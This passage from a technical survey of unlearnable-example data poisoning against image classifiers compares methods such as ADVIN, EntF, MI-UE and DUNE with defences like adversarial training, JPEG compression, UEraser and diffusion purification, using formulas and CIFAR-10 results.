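A poison can lower clean accuracy when the training budget matches its own, but by much less than REM does at small training budgets. When both budgets are 8/255, the best such poisons lower a CIFAR-10 victim's clean accuracy by roughly 9 to 15 points, while REM doesn't lower it at all. Early work on such poisons started from the idea that a poison should act through robust features, since adversarial training discards the non-robust ones.

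### Noise from a robust surrogate

Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, argued that a poison must contain robust features to defeat adversarial training. They said the poisons of Huang and colleagues and Fowl and colleagues had failed because noise from an ordinarily trained surrogate contains mostly non-robust features.

One experiment compared two versions of the class-targeted poison, which pushes every image of a class towards one fixed wrong class. One version was generated with an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and the other with an adversarially trained one, both using 200 steps of PGD and a poison budget of 32/255. Another ResNet-18 was then adversarially trained on each version. Noise from the ordinarily trained model had almost no effect, while noise from the adversarially trained model lowered the victim's robust accuracy from about 50%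 to about 30%.

A budget of 32/255 lets the poisoner change each colour value by up to about an eighth of its full range, and is four times the victim's training budget of 8/255. People can still recognise the objects, but the poison exceeds the training budget, so Tao and colleagues' bound does not cover it. The comparison shows that the surrogate matters when the noise is large, but it does not show what robust features can do when the budgets are equal.

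The choice of wrong class mattered too. Adversarial training still worked when Wang and colleagues pushed each image towards a random class, or towards the surrogate's least likely or most confusable class. Robust accuracy fell, to between 30% and 35%, only when they pushed all images of a class towards the same wrong class. They argue that a consistent rule teaches the victim a false link between features and labels, whereas inconsistent targets resemble the perturbations that adversarial training already produces.

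Their final poison, adversarially inducing noise (ADVIN), also trains the surrogate from scratch on the poisoned images. If y′ is the fixed wrong class for images of class y, the poisoner alternates between

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon_p}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i'\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|v_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon_c}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+v_i),\,y_i'\big)$$

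until the surrogate assigns 99% of the poisoned images to their wrong classes. This usually takes less than one pass through the training set. The released images keep their correct labels, so a victim learns to associate robust features of class y′ with the label y.

On CIFAR-10, a victim trained with a budget of 8/255 classified more than 95% of the poisoned training images correctly under attack, but only 0.57% of test images. The next table gives the results for other training budgets. The poison budget is 32/255 in every row, and the robust accuracies come from a 20-step PGD attack with a radius of 8/255.

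| Training budget | Clean accuracy, clean data | Clean accuracy, ADVIN | Robust accuracy, clean data | Robust accuracy, ADVIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.62 | 18.05 | 29.26 | 0 |
| 4/255 | 90.17 | 22.16 | 41.05 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 85.14 | 56.52 | 51.71 | 0.57 |
| 16/255 | 67.94 | 67.36 | 52.54 | 44.25 |
| 32/255 | 34.50 | 32.53 | 29.38 | 27.83 |

When the training budget equals the poison budget, ADVIN lowers the victim's clean accuracy by two points. Its effect has already gone when the victim trains at half the poison budget, where REM still works well. REM also does more damage than ADVIN to a victim trained at 8/255, with half as much noise. Fu and colleagues used a poison budget of 16/255 to reduce that victim's clean accuracy to 36.37%. A victim who has to train at 32/255 to match ADVIN's budget loses most of its clean accuracy even without poison.

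When Tao and colleagues recommended larger training budgets, they left open how a clean baseline trained at 14/255 would compare with the one they used. The two would probably have been close, because in the columns for clean data, training at 16/255 gives almost the same robust accuracy at 8/255 as training at 8/255 does.

ADVIN is as sensitive to clean data as the other poisons. If one training image in five is clean, the victim's clean accuracy at 8/255 rises from 56.52% to 80.57%. Training on the clean fifth alone gives 73.98%. When all images are poisoned, ADVIN's noise also works on faces, lowering clean accuracy after adversarial training from 81.34% to 40.82% for ten people from the WebFace collection.

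An ablation by Wang and colleagues undermines their claim that robust features are necessary. When they ran ADVIN with an ordinarily trained surrogate, the noise still lowered the victim's robust accuracy by about 46 points and its clean accuracy by about 16. The full method lowered them by a further 5 and 13 points. In the same comparison, Huang and colleagues' error-minimizing noise, which also comes from an ordinarily trained surrogate, left the victim with a robust accuracy of 13.34%. A likely reason is that patterns of up to 32/255 can survive perturbations of 8/255 even if the surrogate was not trained to rely on such patterns.

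### Entangled features

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reported the first strong result at equal budgets in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*. Their poison, EntF, makes images from different classes share features, so that the classes are harder to tell apart, instead of giving the victim an easy false rule.

The poisoner first trains a reference model adversarially on clean data. In the example commands of the code that Wen and colleagues published, its radius is 4/255 and the poison budget is 8/255. Let g(x) stand for the features that this model computes from an image before it decides on a class. The poisoner averages g(x) over all the training images of each class c to get the class centroid μ_c, then uses PGD to solve one of two problems for every image:

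$$\text{EntF-push:}\quad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon_p}\big\|g(x+\delta)-\mu_y\big\|_2, \qquad\qquad \text{EntF-pull:}\quad \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon_p}\big\|g(x+\delta)-\mu_{y'}\big\|_2.$$

Li and colleagues describe the push version as moving an image away from the centroid of its own class, in whatever direction is easiest, and the pull version as moving it towards the centroid of the nearest other class, y′. Because the reference model is adversarially trained, distances between its features mostly reflect robust features, so the noise has to change those.

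EntF-pull resembles an approach that Wang and colleagues had rejected, which was to target the class most easily confused with each image. But they were looking for a collapse in robust accuracy, and might not have been impressed by a loss of about ten points in clean accuracy.

With both budgets at 8/255, EntF lowered the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by 13.31 points. Wen and colleagues report that this is seven times the drop from existing methods, which implies that those methods lowered accuracy by about two points. They also compare EntF's effect to discarding 83% of the training data. That comparison is plausible because clean accuracy fell by 11 points when Wang and colleagues trained on a clean fifth of CIFAR-10 instead of the full set, and Tao and colleagues found the same.

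To a victim who uses adversarial training, 50,000 poisoned photographs are therefore about as useful as 8,500 clean ones. The poison makes the data considerably less useful, but far from unlearnable. The comparison also suggests that someone with only a few hundred clean images would still gain by adding the poisoned ones.

Wen and colleagues report that the poison also works when the training budget exceeds the poison budget, when only part of the data is poisoned, and when the victim uses an architecture the poisoner has not seen. It also withstood ensemble defences and adaptive ones, which the victim designs with knowledge of the attack. The result for larger training budgets matters most for the theory, because a larger budget lets a victim recover robustness against hypocritical perturbations but makes it even harder to separate classes that this poison has moved together.

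Wen and colleagues also conclude that non-robust features matter for poisoning ordinary models and robust features for poisoning adversarially trained ones. Because a poisoner usually does not know which kind of model the victim will train, they combined both kinds of features in a hybrid attack and showed that one poison can harm both. They write that entangled features make data less useful with or without adversarial training, but in a later comparison by Zhu and colleagues, EntF alone lowered accuracy after ordinary training only from 94.45% to 91.96%.

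### How EntF fits the bound

EntF is consistent with the bound that Tao and colleagues proved in 2021, because the bound guarantees good clean accuracy only when the victim's model classifies most of the poisoned images correctly under attack.

Even without a poison, adversarial training can leave many training images misclassified under attack. Wang and colleagues' model correctly classified about 70% of its clean CIFAR-10 training images under attack at 8/255, so the inequality would have guaranteed a clean accuracy of only about 70% on those images. The model's actual clean accuracy on test images was 85.14%, and a loss of 13 points would still leave it above 70%. Early experiments exceeded the guarantee by so much that people came to expect 85% from it.

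Tao and colleagues' toy model can show how such a poison leads the victim to learn a worse classifier. Let every coordinate have a standard deviation of 1, and let both budgets be 0.2. One strong coordinate has a mean of 1 in the direction of the label, and 100 medium ones have a mean of 0.3. The medium coordinates are robust at this budget because an attacker can lower their mean to 0.1 but cannot reverse its sign. Adversarial training on clean data therefore keeps them, with weights of 0.8 for the strong coordinate and 0.1 for each medium one.

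Now the poisoner shifts every coordinate by 0.2 against the label. The medium means fall to 0.1, and adversarial training subtracts another 0.2, which leaves nothing. In general, a feature of strength m survives with a weight proportional to

$$\max\big(m-\epsilon_p-\epsilon_t,\;0\big),$$

so at equal budgets the victim drops every feature weaker than 2ε. Adversarial training on clean data would have dropped only those weaker than ε.

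| Classifier | Worst-case accuracy on the poisoned data | Accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| All coordinates (the result of adversarial training on clean data) | 34.2% | 99.85% |
| Strong coordinate only (the result of adversarial training on poisoned data) | 72.6% | 84.1% |

Both rows satisfy the bound. The victim picks the lower row because it looks twice as good on the poisoned data, and loses almost 16 points of clean accuracy. Ordinary training on the same data would lose less than a tenth of a point, since it subtracts nothing and keeps the medium coordinates. Real EntF noise is more complicated than a uniform shift, but it also lowers clean accuracy much more under adversarial training than under ordinary training.

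The 2021 version of this model had a strong coordinate and very weak ones, but no medium-strength features for a small poison to attack, whereas images presumably contain many of them.

### Raising the Bayes error

A more recent poison moves the classes together by a different route. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, a different group from the one that tested stickers, start from the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given distribution. This is the Bayes error,

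$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1-\max_c\,p(y=c\mid x)\Big],$$

and it is zero if every image belongs to one class beyond doubt. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so they estimate them from neighbouring images. The estimated probability that image i belongs to class c is the share of nearby images with that label, weighted by a similarity function s:

$$\hat p(c\mid x_i)=\frac{\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[y_j=c]\;s\big(g(x_j),g(x_i)\big)}{\sum_{j\neq i}s\big(g(x_j),g(x_i)\big)}.$$

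Here g is again a network that turns images into features, a ResNet-18. The poisoner changes all the images by gradient ascent to raise the estimated error, clipping the changes to 8/255 after each step. On CIFAR-10 the estimate rose from 5.65% to 24.53%.

The theorems prove less than the word "provably" in the title suggests. They show that the estimated Bayes error does not fall during the procedure if the steps are small enough, and that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of images grows. But the estimate depends on which features g picks up, and people can still recognise the altered photographs, so the labels are not really in doubt for as many as a quarter of them. The Bayes error of the poisoned images also limits accuracy only on poisoned images, while the attack is supposed to lower accuracy on clean ones. After ordinary training the victim got only 28.12% of clean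 test images right, far below the 75.47% that a Bayes error of 24.53% would allow.

Adversarial training on the poisoned data reaches 74.5% clean accuracy, which the paper describes as 21.5% lower than training on the original examples. That figure implies a baseline of about 95%, the accuracy of an ordinarily trained model on clean data. The paper does not specify the budget for adversarial training. If it was 8/255, a suitable baseline would be between 82% and 85%, as in the experiments of Tao, Wang and Zhu and their colleagues. The poison would then account for roughly 8 to 11 points of the drop, similar to the effect of EntF, and adversarial training would account for the rest.

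More unusually, the method also lowers accuracy under ordinary training when only part of the data is poisoned. A model trained on a clean half of CIFAR-10 reached 91.16% accuracy, and adding the other half in poisoned form lowered this to 69.68%. When the other half was poisoned with Huang and colleagues' noise instead, accuracy rose to 92.51%. A poison that does harm even when half the data is clean would be much more useful to people who control only their own photographs. Zhang and colleagues did not report results for the same mixture under adversarial training, a setting in which REM, SEM, min-max-min noise and ADVIN all lose most of their effect.

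### Mutual information and compact classes

Zhu and colleagues' 2026 poison, MI-UE (mutual information unlearnable examples), takes nearly the opposite approach to EntF. It pulls images of the same class together and keeps different classes apart, and it still lowers accuracy when the training budget matches its own.

Mutual information measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. If Z stands for the features that a victim computes from a clean image and Z′ for those it computes from the poisoned version, it is

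$$I(Z,Z')=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(Z,Z')}{p(Z)\,p(Z')}\right].$$

Mutual information is zero when two variables are independent. Zhu and colleagues estimated it for nine poisons after ordinary training and found it lower for all of them than for random noise. Stronger poisons tended to lower it more, with a rank correlation of 0.78 between the loss of mutual information and the loss of accuracy. Linear separability, the criterion Zhu, Yu and Gao had used, tracked the strength of the poison much less closely, with a rank correlation of 0.28 for poisoned images and 0.03 for the noise alone.

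They conclude that poisons work by reducing mutual information, but their own figures for adversarial training make this hard to accept. Error-minimizing noise lowered the mutual information estimate by 0.072 after ordinary training and by 0.073 after adversarial training at 8/255, yet accuracy fell by 70 points in the first case and half a point in the second. Low mutual information may well accompany a successful poison, but it isn't enough to make a poison succeed.

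Mutual information is difficult to optimize directly, so Zhu and colleagues derived an upper bound that shrinks when the features of each class vary less. The bound also contains a conditional entropy term, which they treat as constant although it can change with the noise. This term has a plus sign in the theorem and a minus sign in the proof. The theory is therefore better as a motivation for the method than as a guarantee.

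In practice the poisoner minimizes a loss that compares the images in a batch with one another. If z_j stands for the features of poisoned image j, scaled to unit length, the main part of the loss is

$$\log\left(1+\frac{\sum_{k:\,y_k\neq y_j}\exp(z_j\cdot z_k/\tau)}{\sum_{k:\,y_k=y_j}\exp(z_j\cdot z_k/\tau)}\right).$$

The product z_j · z_k is the cosine similarity of two images, which is 1 if their features point in the same direction. The constant τ, set to 0.1, determines how strongly the most similar images count. The loss falls when an image becomes more similar to its own class and less similar to the others. Another term penalizes the distance between features. Removing it raises accuracy after ordinary training on CIFAR-10 only from 9.95% to 10.09%, whereas removing the similarity term raises it to 51.65%.

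The poisoner alternates between updating the noise with this loss and training the surrogate on the poisoned images with the usual classification loss. The surrogate never trains against an attack. On CIFAR-10, the procedure takes about 3.6 hours on one GPU, about one and a half times as long as generating error-minimizing noise.

### The comparison across training budgets

Zhu and colleagues tested MI-UE and nine other poisons against ResNet-18 victims on CIFAR-10, all with a poison budget of 8/255. GUE, one of the nine, models poisoning as a game in which the poisoner moves before the victim. The figures are clean accuracies in per cent.

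| Training data | Ordinary training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.45 | 91.95 | 89.77 | 87.54 | 85.10 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 24.17 | 52.81 | 84.29 | 85.42 | 84.57 |
| Error-maximizing noise | 11.21 | 22.48 | 88.14 | 85.48 | 82.70 |
| GUE | 12.04 | 17.66 | 71.21 | 86.54 | 84.37 |
| REM | 22.94 | 30.64 | 39.45 | 81.91 | 85.99 |
| SEM | 14.78 | 19.41 | 29.77 | 86.82 | 85.99 |
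| EntF | 91.96 | 81.38 | 77.95 | 76.84 | 75.72 |
| MI-UE | 9.95 | 17.39 | 31.79 | 45.55 | 70.56 |

The other three poisons cost the victim less than 1.5 points at training budgets of 4/255 and above.

REM and SEM still work when the training budget is exactly half the poison budget. At that budget, 4/255, Zhu and colleagues' table shows REM lowering accuracy by 50 points and SEM by 60. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless write that both poisons work only below half. Their appendix is more accurate, describing the poisons as failing above half. Even that is slightly too strict for REM, which still lowers accuracy by almost six points at 6/255, while SEM lowers it by less than one.

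They also describe EntF as effective only at large training budgets. This is true of ordinary training, where EntF lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, but not of adversarial training with a small budget. The difference is easier to see after subtracting each accuracy from the clean baseline in the same column, because the baseline falls as the training budget grows.

| Training budget | Loss from REM | Loss from SEM | Loss from EntF | Loss from MI-UE |
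|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 71.5 | 79.7 | 2.5 | 84.5 |
| 2/255 | 61.3 | 72.5 | 10.6 | 74.6 |
| 4/255 | 50.3 | 60.0 | 11.8 | 58.0 |
| 6/255 | 5.6 | 0.7 | 10.7 | 42.0 |
| 8/255 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 9.4 | 14.5 |

EntF does slightly more harm at 2/255 than at 8/255, but its effect hardly varies across nonzero training budgets. It looks weak at small budgets only because the other poisons do much more damage there. A poisoner who expects a victim to train at 2/255 would do better with a different poison, which may be what Zhu and colleagues meant.

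At 8/255, EntF lowers the victim's clean accuracy by 9.4 points in this comparison, whereas Wen and colleagues reported a drop of 13.31 points. The training schedules may explain the discrepancy. The discrepancy makes MI-UE's advantage over EntF at equal budgets uncertain. That advantage is five points in Zhu and colleagues' runs but only about one point if Wen and colleagues' figure is right.

The advantage at 6/255 is much clearer, and it affects which training budget a victim should choose. Against MI-UE, a victim who trains at 6/255 reaches only 45.55% clean accuracy, compared with 70.56% at 8/255. Zhu, Yu and Gao had found that clean accuracy peaks at 6/255 for three other poisons of 8/255, so a training budget somewhat below the poison's had seemed best. If the victim does not know which of the poisons in the table is in the data, 8/255 is the safest of the five budgets. It is also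 the largest one tested, so a larger budget might recover more accuracy.

The jump of 25 points between 6/255 and 8/255 is consistent with the bound, which gives no guarantee below 8/255. Below that budget, the victim may fit the poisoned images well and still fail on clean ones. At 8/255 this can't happen except through ordinary overfitting, so the poison has to keep the victim's adversarial loss high, as EntF does. It is unclear how a poison designed to make classes compact and easy to separate does this, and mutual information does not explain it.

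The comparison measures clean accuracy only, so the rows for REM and SEM do not show how much robustness these poisons remove at 8/255.

### Do these poisons need robust features?

Tao and colleagues' explanation of why adversarial training should work applies only to poisons that act through non-robust features, so a poison made from robust features does not contradict it.

EntF contradicts the practical rule that others drew from this work, that a victim who trains at the poison budget has almost nothing to fear. The rule has to hold for whatever features the poisoner picks, because the victim can't control that choice. The contradiction therefore remains even if EntF uses what a defender of the rule would call the wrong kind of feature.

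Whether a feature counts as robust also depends on the perturbation radius. In the toy example above, the medium coordinates are robust to a perturbation of 0.2 but not to one of 0.4. Adversarial training on clean data perturbs them by at most 0.2, but on poisoned data the poison and the training perturbation can add up to 0.4. Whether EntF attacks robust features therefore depends on which radius the definition uses.

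The poisoner's need for an adversarially trained surrogate is less certain. The strongest evidence for it was that REM stopped working when Liu and colleagues and Fang and colleagues gave its surrogate ordinary training. But MI-UE's surrogate never trains against an attack, and its noise still lowers accuracy by 42 points at a training budget of 6/255 and by more than 14 at 8/255. The noise must contain patterns that withstand considerable perturbation, but these come from the loss rather than from a robust surrogate. A natural next experiment is to combine that loss with an adversarially trained surrogate, which might make the poison stronger at equal budgets.

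## Do these poisons survive defences other than adversarial training?

REM and SEM mostly do not survive other defences on CIFAR-10. A victim who compresses the poisoned images as JPEG files and then trains normally gets about 81% clean accuracy on either poison, and cleaning the images with a diffusion model gives 82% to 87%. DUNE, a poison from 2026, is much more resistant, though some combinations of defences weaken it too.

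*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* introduces DUNE and provides the widest comparison, testing DUNE alongside twelve older poisons. The table shows the paper's results for REM and SEM as the clean accuracy (%) of a ResNet-18.

| Defence | REM | SEM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.81 | 15.94 |
| Adversarial training | 59.12 | 32.43 |
| Conversion to greyscale | 66.16 | 31.94 |
| JPEG compression | 80.99 | 81.58 |
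| Highest-loss augmentation (UEraser) | 43.34 | 39.29 |
| Orthogonal projection | 30.18 | 15.99 |
| Diffusion purification (ECLIPSE) | 82.05 | 85.82 |

Adversarial training looks weak here, probably because of its budget. The paper does not state the budget, but its figure for SEM is almost the same as the 31.92% that Yixin Liu and colleagues measured at 4/255. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) reports 87.07% after adversarial training on REM data at 8/255, almost the same as the 87.16% on clean data. So with the right budget, adversarial training works at least as well against REM as compressing the images.

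### Compressing the images

In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) showed that simple compression weakens all twelve poisons they tried, and urged other researchers to stop believing that no practical countermeasure exists. They mainly used greyscale conversion and JPEG compression, which remove different kinds of noise.

Greyscale conversion replaces a pixel's three colour values with one weighted average, commonly 0.299 times red plus 0.587 times green plus 0.114 times blue. If the poison adds 8 to red and subtracts 8 from blue, the average changes by only about 1.5. Greyscale therefore works against noise made of coloured patches, but does little against noise that brightens or darkens all three channels together.

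JPEG cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and writes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat one to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds the strength c of each pattern to a multiple of some step q:

$$c \;\mapsto\; q\cdot\mathrm{round}(c/q).$$

The steps are larger for finer patterns. At a quality setting of 10 out of 100, the standard step for the finest patterns in brightness is 255, so any strength below about 127 rounds to zero. Noise of at most 8 per pixel can add at most 64 to any single pattern, so JPEG usually erases the fine part of the noise completely. The step for the flat pattern is only 80, and shifting the whole block evenly by 25 adds 200 to it, so most of the shift survives.

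Compression also damages the image itself. In the comparison above, accuracy with JPEG is between 79% and 82% for nearly every poison, which suggests that the remaining loss comes almost entirely from the compression.

JPEG compression's success against REM doesn't extend to larger photographs. On a hundred classes of ImageNet, *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* reports 24.23% accuracy after JPEG compression of REM data, little better than the 20.93% without a defence and worse than the 31.65% from adversarial training. Greyscale gives 41.55%. The paper does not explain why JPEG does so poorly on these images. REM's noise may be smoother on large images, so an 8 by 8 block contains less fine detail for JPEG to remove.

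The evidence on hypocritical perturbations comes from *Learning the Unlearnable* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023). It tested the 2021 version, which is designed to lower the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained models. JPEG compression raised accuracy from 72.12% to 84.77%, and adversarial training at 4/255 raised it to 88.90%. The 72.12% baseline is uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives 23.69% for ordinary training on this poison.

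### Training on the worst augmentation

Ordinary augmentation hardly helps against REM. When Qin and colleagues added Cutout, MixUp or CutMix, which blank out or blend parts of the training images, the victim stayed below 35%. Their own defence, UEraser, uses stronger transformations and picks the ones that the model finds hardest:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{T\in\mathcal{A}}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

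This is the objective of adversarial training with a transformation T in place of a small perturbation. The set 𝒜 combines random cloud-like changes of brightness, a shuffle of the colour channels, and a standard suite of rotations, shears and colour changes. For each image, UEraser draws five random combinations and trains on the one with the highest loss. Later in training it draws only one, to save time. The transformations change pixel values by far more than 8/255 but leave the object recognisable, so they break the link between the noise and the label without breaking the real content's link to it.

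Qin and colleagues report that UEraser reaches 91.02% accuracy on REM data, compared with 80.78% for the best form of compression and 49.17% for adversarial training at 4/255. On hypocritical data it reaches 87.59%, slightly below adversarial training. UEraser still reached at least 89% when the poisoner anticipated it and used the same transformations to craft ordinary error-minimizing noise. Qin and colleagues did not try this with REM.

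The table at the start of this section gives UEraser only 43.34% on REM data, less than half the 91% originally reported. Shorter training may explain the gap. Qin and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and warn that even the light version of their method needs more than 150 to converge, whereas *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* gives 80 epochs as its general setting. Three groups have also tested UEraser on an older poison made from autoregressive patterns. Qin and colleagues report 93.16%, and *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* reports 45.83%. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, trained for 200 epochs and got 89.36%. The low figures therefore probably understate how well UEraser works, and 91% on REM is the more believable result, though nobody has repeated that exact experiment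 with the longer schedule.

Dang and colleagues replace UEraser's random draws with a directed search. They first train a surrogate on the poisoned data until it relies on the noise, then freeze it and learn which of up to 18 operations raise its loss the most. To make this choice differentiable, they apply every operation and blend the results with adjustable weights. Two penalties keep the transformed image close to the original, one measured in pixels and the other in a pretrained network's features.

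The tests of this method covered six older poisons but not REM, SEM, EntF or hypocritical perturbations, so its value against the poisons discussed here is unknown. The results on those six give little reason to expect it to do well. On error-minimizing noise, the search reached 80.0%, random draws from the same operations reached 77.29%, and UEraser reached 83.88%. UEraser also beat the search on the other five poisons, although random draws did slightly better than UEraser on one of them. A policy learned on error-minimizing noise transferred badly to autoregressive noise, where it reached 22.10%.

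### Projecting out a linear shortcut

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability attacks create shortcuts*, found that the noise in most availability poisons is almost linearly separable once the clean images are subtracted. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues turned this into a cheap defence. They train a linear classifier on the poisoned images, with a 3,072 by 10 weight matrix W, and compute an orthonormal basis Q for the directions it uses. Then they remove those directions from every image:

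$$W = QR, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = (I - QQ^{\top})\,x'.$$

The victim trains normally on the result, which has lost at most ten of its 3,072 dimensions.

This defence works very well when every image of a class carries the same noise. For example, it restores accuracy to 89.98% against class-wise error-minimizing noise. It does not help against REM, where the victim's accuracy is 25.83% with the defence and 26.86% without it. The 2026 comparison also finds no effect on REM, and none on SEM.

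Separable noise is easy to remove only if it is also simple. REM's noise is perfectly separable on its own, but the linear classifier has to detect it in the poisoned photographs. REM also adds a different pattern to each image, so ten directions do not capture the noise.

In the same paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested whether a network trained on poisoned data has learned anything useful that its final layer doesn't use. They retrained only the last layer, on 5,000 clean images. For REM, the best result was 41.02%, not far above the 35.97% from a network with random weights. For error-maximizing noise, it was 69.99%. So the network learns little that is useful from REM-poisoned data, and retraining the last layer is not a practical way to recover accuracy. Tao and colleagues got 63.90% from adversarial training on 5,000 clean images alone.

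### Purifying the images

A purifier rebuilds each training image in the hope that the noise will not survive. Diffusion purification relies on a generative model that has learned to remove Gaussian noise step by step. The victim first drowns the poison in random noise z,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x' + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;z, \qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I),$$

where a smaller ᾱ means more noise, and then lets the model denoise the result. With too little noise the poison survives, and with too much the model invents a different picture. A variational autoencoder compresses the image to a short code and reconstructs it from that. If the code has little room, the model has to drop detail, and the poison should go with it.

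*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* reports 87.16% accuracy on REM data with the diffusion method AVATAR, 82.05% with ECLIPSE and 70.85% with the autoencoder D-VAE. All three beat the 59.12% for adversarial training in the same paper, but only AVATAR matches the 87.07% from adversarial training at 8/255.

A purifier has to learn what normal images look like from some set of training images. If it needs clean images of the same classes, the victim already has some of the data that the poison is supposed to withhold, and could also train on those images directly. If it can learn from other photographs, the defence is much more worrying for data owners, since anyone can download such a purifier.

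### Starting from pretrained weights

Nearly all the experiments on these poisons train a network from random weights. In practice, many people take a network pretrained on a large public dataset such as ImageNet and fine-tune it on their own data. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how this affects several poisons. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with REM noise of 8/255.

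| Network | From random weights, REM | Pretrained, REM | Pretrained, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15.18 | 74.46 | 84.10 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.57 | 85.06 | 86.48 |
| VGG-11 | 47.68 | 63.32 | 88.39 |
| DenseNet-121 | 41.54 | 61.05 | 87.17 |

Pretraining removes most of REM's effect on the two residual networks, but less of it on the other two networks. On CIFAR-100, a pretrained ResNet-18 loses half a percentage point of accuracy. The main experiments do not compare pretraining with adversarial training.

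Li and colleagues attribute this to features the network already has. A network starting from random weights learns the noise more easily than the shape of a truck. A pretrained network can already recognise something like a truck, so it needs only a small adjustment to use the real content. To test this, they gradually replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, and accuracy fell as they replaced more. Adding JPEG compression to pretraining gives about 78% accuracy on REM data.

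A poisoner can prepare for pretrained victims. REM noise made with a pretrained surrogate lowers the ResNet-18 to 56.08%. BAIT, the poison that Li and colleagues designed for this purpose, lowers it to 14.40%. BAIT learns one noise pattern per class. While the surrogate trains on normally labelled poisoned images, the poisoner adjusts the pattern for class j so that adding it to an image of any other class i makes the surrogate answer j:

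$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j\big), \qquad i\neq j.$$

The pattern therefore has to override real content that the network recognises. It withstands moderate JPEG compression, keeping the victim's accuracy down to 27.48% at quality 20, but accuracy recovers to 68.08% at quality 10. Orthogonal projection may also defeat BAIT easily, because all images of a class share one pattern. This is a guess, since the main experiments test BAIT against JPEG, Cutout, CutMix and Mixup, but not orthogonal projection.

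### DUNE adds a colour shift

Because the defences above remove different things, DUNE adds two kinds of noise to each image. The spatial noise is close to Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted poison. It uses PGD within 8/255 to push every image towards the class three places later in the list, so airplanes move towards cats. The colour noise adds one constant to each of the red, green and blue channels, with the same three constants for every image in a class. A simple search finds constants that push the class in the same wrong direction. Both kinds of noise use five snapshots of a ResNet-18 from different points in its training as surrogates, instead of a single model.

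*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* also tests the two parts separately on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Spatial noise only | Colour shift only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.77 | 20.70 | 12.54 |
| Adversarial training | 77.50 | 28.96 | 24.41 |
| Greyscale | 9.82 | 64.44 | 11.85 |
| JPEG | 80.65 | 31.93 | 31.18 |

Adversarial training and JPEG compression undo the spatial noise but not the colour shift. Greyscale removes much of the colour shift and leaves the spatial noise, so each of these defences fails when the poison contains both. UEraser, orthogonal projection and COIN (a random image-warping defence against another family of poisons) also leave the victim's accuracy below 20%. Accuracy reaches 26.73% with AVATAR, 39.84% with D-VAE and 57.49% with ECLIPSE, the best single defence.

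These results come from a different budget from REM's. Only the spatial part has to stay within 8/255. The colour part is limited by a penalty that applies once the image differs too much from the original on three measures of similarity. The first measure would allow an even shift of about 25/255 in every channel, although the other two may hold it lower. DUNE's poisons can therefore fall outside the ball that Tao and colleagues' bound covers, as Zhang and colleagues' stickers do, so their resistance to adversarial training is little evidence that poisons limited to 8/255 can resist it.

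There is also an obvious way to attack the colour shift. If the victim subtracts from each channel its own average over the image, any constant c disappears:

$$(x+c)-\mathrm{mean}(x+c) \;=\; x-\mathrm{mean}(x).$$

Normalizing each channel and then applying JPEG raises accuracy to 67.97%, the highest figure reported for DUNE but still 13 points below the accuracy JPEG recovers from the spatial noise alone. Clipping at black and white may preserve part of the shift. The paper combines this normalization only with JPEG, so we don't know how well it would work with adversarial training or purification.

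On the ImageNet subset, DUNE is clearly weak against UEraser. A victim model trained on DUNE data with UEraser reaches 49.22% accuracy, almost the same as the 51.64% it reaches on REM data, while the other four defences tested there leave accuracy at 15% or less. The tests do not cover fine-tuning a pretrained network.

### Robust accuracy and extra data

All the recovered accuracies in this section are clean accuracies. None of the papers that give them reports how the repaired models perform under attack, and none tests EntF or the stability version of hypocritical perturbations.

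Compression, UEraser, projection, purification and fine-tuning all end in ordinary training, which leaves a model with no robust accuracy at 8/255 even when the data are clean. A victim who wants robustness would have to clean the images first and then train adversarially on them. It is hard to predict from theory whether this would work, because a strong purifier can move an image further from the clean original than the poison did. The guarantee depends on that distance, so it may weaken even though the harmful pattern is gone. In the closest experiment, Tao and colleagues combined adversarial training with Gaussian blur and recovered less than half of the lost robust accuracy, whereas a larger training budget recovered all of it.

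The earlier experiments with partly poisoned training sets come close to testing adversarial training with extra clean data, but they replaced poisoned images with clean ones instead of enlarging the training set. Making 20% of the images clean removed nearly all of REM's effect at a training budget of 4/255, while making 10% clean restored less than a third of the robustness lost to hypocritical perturbations.

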